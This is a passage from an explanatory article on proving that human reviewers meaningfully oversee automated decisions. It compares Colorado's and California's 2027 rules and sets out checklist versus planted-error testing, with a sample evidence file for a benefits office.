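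The ban on defaulting prohibits reviewers from deferring to the automated decision, but an auditor can't detect deference from ordinary records. The auditor would need other evidence, such as how a reviewer handles test files with refusals known to be wrong.

The adopted rules help by forbidding AI assistance in this review, according to Staney. The organisation must confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. The reviews will also produce fresh human judgments, which an evaluator could compare with the algorithm's decisions. However, like the appeals at Cigna, the reviews can't provide an overall error rate because they cover only people who complained.

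An organisation must also explain a tool's role within 30 days of an adverse decision, so it has to decide quickly whether it accepts that the tool had an influence. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would have required the explanation to describe the role of any human reviewers too. In one of the draft's examples, an employer tells a rejected candidate that the automated score counted equally with interviewers' scores. The employer would then find it hard to argue later that the score was insignificant.

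For at least three years, organisations must keep records that demonstrate compliance. The statute mentions software versions and change logs as examples, but not test results or reviewers' notes. An organisation that wants to rebut the presumption will still need the notes, because a reviewer is unlikely to remember one application from two years ago.

### Are Colorado's rules in force?

Colorado's attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In early December, Staney described the rules as adopted but not yet final. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, which gives individuals no new right to sue. Organisations have 60 days to correct a violation.

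Enforcement is also on hold because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging the law in federal court. The law firm Proskauer says that an order of 27 April 2026 bars enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order dates from when an earlier AI law was on the books, but xAI's deadline for that request is 28 days after the final adoption of rules for any replacement law. If 19 November counts as the adoption date, the deadline would be 17 December. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the order also protects companies from penalties and investigation for alleged violations during the pause.

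It may therefore be some time before anyone learns how much evidence Colorado will accept. Starting to keep records now would still be sensible, because organisations can't reconstruct a reviewer's independent judgment afterwards.

### California's narrower test

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027, but they apply only when a tool substantially replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), an article for privacy professionals, sets out what counts as human involvement. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, examine it alongside any other information relevant to the case, and have the power to decide differently as a result.

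This resembles Colorado's list, but it works differently. In California, a tool falls outside the rules if a qualified person really analyses each case, even if the tool influences that person, whereas Colorado's rules cover the same tool unless the organisation can rebut the presumption of influence. A company could use the same records of training, authority and analysis in both states, but evidence that is enough in California might not be enough in Colorado.

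The two laws also cover different organisations. Zweifel-Keegan notes that California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or data use, and don't include public benefits. Colorado's law has no size threshold and does include public benefits, but it applies to persons "doing business in Colorado". A public agency would first have to establish whether it fits that description.

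### Checklists or tests?

All these authorities have to choose between evidence that is easy to inspect and evidence that shows whether oversight works. Langer and colleagues describe this choice as a range from checklists to empirical tests.

An auditor using a checklist confirms facts such as whether reviewers have been trained and whether the system has a stop button. This is quick and familiar from other kinds of product regulation. But there is no natural limit to what a checklist could include, from reviewers' skills to the length of their shifts, and it is unclear how often to repeat it. An organisation can also justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one available.

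In an empirical test, researchers record whether people overseeing the system for a set period notice and correct its bad outputs. Researchers can also compare designs, such as several ways of explaining a recommendation. The objection is that such studies are expensive: they require people who know how to design and interpret them, one study may not be enough, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Someone also has to decide whether to repeat the test after each software update or change of staff.

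To estimate roughly how much time this takes, suppose the benefits office builds 50 cases with planted errors and 50 matched correct cases at two hours each, and its reviewers spend 20 minutes on each case. That takes about 233 hours. If experts also spend 20 minutes on each of 580 rechecked cases, the total is about 430 hours, or 13% of the 3,300 hours that reviewers spend on their ordinary work. That is a lot of time, but it seems reasonable for an office making 10,000 decisions about people's income.

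A small organisation would find it much harder. With 500 cases a year, reviewers would spend only 167 hours on ordinary work, less than the time needed for the planted cases. Small organisations that use the same software could share a set of test cases, although differences in staff and workload would still affect the results. Langer and colleagues have a related concern that unclear standards may discourage small businesses from using AI at all.

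They suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. This would save money, but an organisation with excellent paperwork and inattentive reviewers would clearly pass the checklist, so nobody would test it. It would be safer to use the checklist to exclude arrangements that can't work, such as allowing 72 seconds per case, and then run at least a small test wherever the decisions could seriously harm people. The size of the test could depend on the number of decisions and the harm a mistake would cause.

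### An evidence file for the benefits office

A regulator may want to know whether someone properly reviewed a particular claim, or whether the office's reviewers are effective in general. The office's evidence file should contain both a record of each case and a report on the reviewers' overall performance, because one is a poor substitute for the other. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors may still have approved Claim 4,127 without reading it, and a perfect record of that review doesn't show how well they handled the other 9,999 claims.

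The case record might look like this for a refused housing claim:

| Time | Record |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | Reviewer opens the claim form, two payslips and the tenancy agreement |
| 10:12 | Reviewer locks a first decision: refuse, because monthly income is £60 over the limit |
| 10:13 | Software displays the algorithm's recommendation: refuse |
| 10:15 | Reviewer confirms the refusal |

The record should also identify the software version, the reviewer's training and the rule that allows the reviewer to override without a manager's approval. In Colorado, the record would be strong evidence against the presumption of influence, because the entry at 10:12 shows that the reviewer reached the decision from other information before seeing the recommendation. Without that entry, the record would show only that the reviewer opened the right documents and agreed with the algorithm.

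The record doesn't prove that the refusal was correct. If the payslips were from the previous year, a careful reviewer could have made the same mistake as the algorithm.

The performance report needs to cover conditions, conduct and results. Suppose the office's ten reviewers each handle 1,000 cases in ten weeks and perform like Group A:

| Evidence | Finding | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditions** | | |
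| Time available | 21 minutes per case | |
| Authority | Reviewers can override without approval | |
| **Conduct** | | |
| Opened all required documents before deciding | 188 of 200 sampled cases (94%) | 90% to 97% |
| Matched the algorithm with its recommendation hidden | 80% | 77% to 82% |
| Matched the algorithm with its recommendation shown | 96% | 95% to 97% |
| **Results** | | |
| Planted errors caught | 30 of 50 (60%) | 46% to 72% |
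| Overrides that experts found justified | 75 of 100 (75%) | 66% to 82% |
| Net errors prevented in 10,000 cases | 200 | 125 to 260 |

Group B could match much of the first half of this table. Its reviewers could have the same time and authority, open the same documents without reading them and override the same 4% of recommendations. But they would catch about two of the 50 planted errors, and experts would find only about 5% of their overrides justified. An authority that accepts only evidence of conditions and conduct could approve both groups.

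The comparison of hidden and shown recommendations could cause the office a legal problem. If all the extra agreement is with correct recommendations, as in Group C, the comparison is good evidence that review is successful. But it is also good evidence that the algorithm influences decisions, which could undermine an organisation's attempt to rebut Colorado's presumption. An office that hopes to avoid the law therefore has a reason never to run the comparison, while one that accepts that the law covers its algorithm can use it freely.

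Poor results create a similar problem. If the office reports that its reviewers caught only 10 of 25 planted immigration errors, a claimant's lawyer may use that figure against it. An office that never tested its reviewers avoids this risk. Regulators could reduce the disadvantage by treating a lack of results as a failing in itself and by giving credit to organisations that find and fix a weakness. Colorado's 60-day period for correcting violations partly does this. In any case, the office should record how it responded to the immigration errors, such as by rewriting the guidance, and the result of the next test.

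The file should include any targets that reviewers work under, since a court may ask how the office evaluates its reviewers, as in the nH Predict lawsuit. It should also name whoever ran the tests and explain how they chose the cases. A score of 30 out of 50 is much weaker evidence if a manager picked the errors after seeing which ones reviewers usually catch.

Finally, each result needs a date and a software version. The EDPS recommends reassessing oversight whenever the system changes, because an update can make reviewers' training obsolete. If the office replaces its algorithm in March, a test from January shows only how well reviewers caught the old algorithm's mistakes. The office should mark that result as out of date and plant errors of the kind the new algorithm makes.
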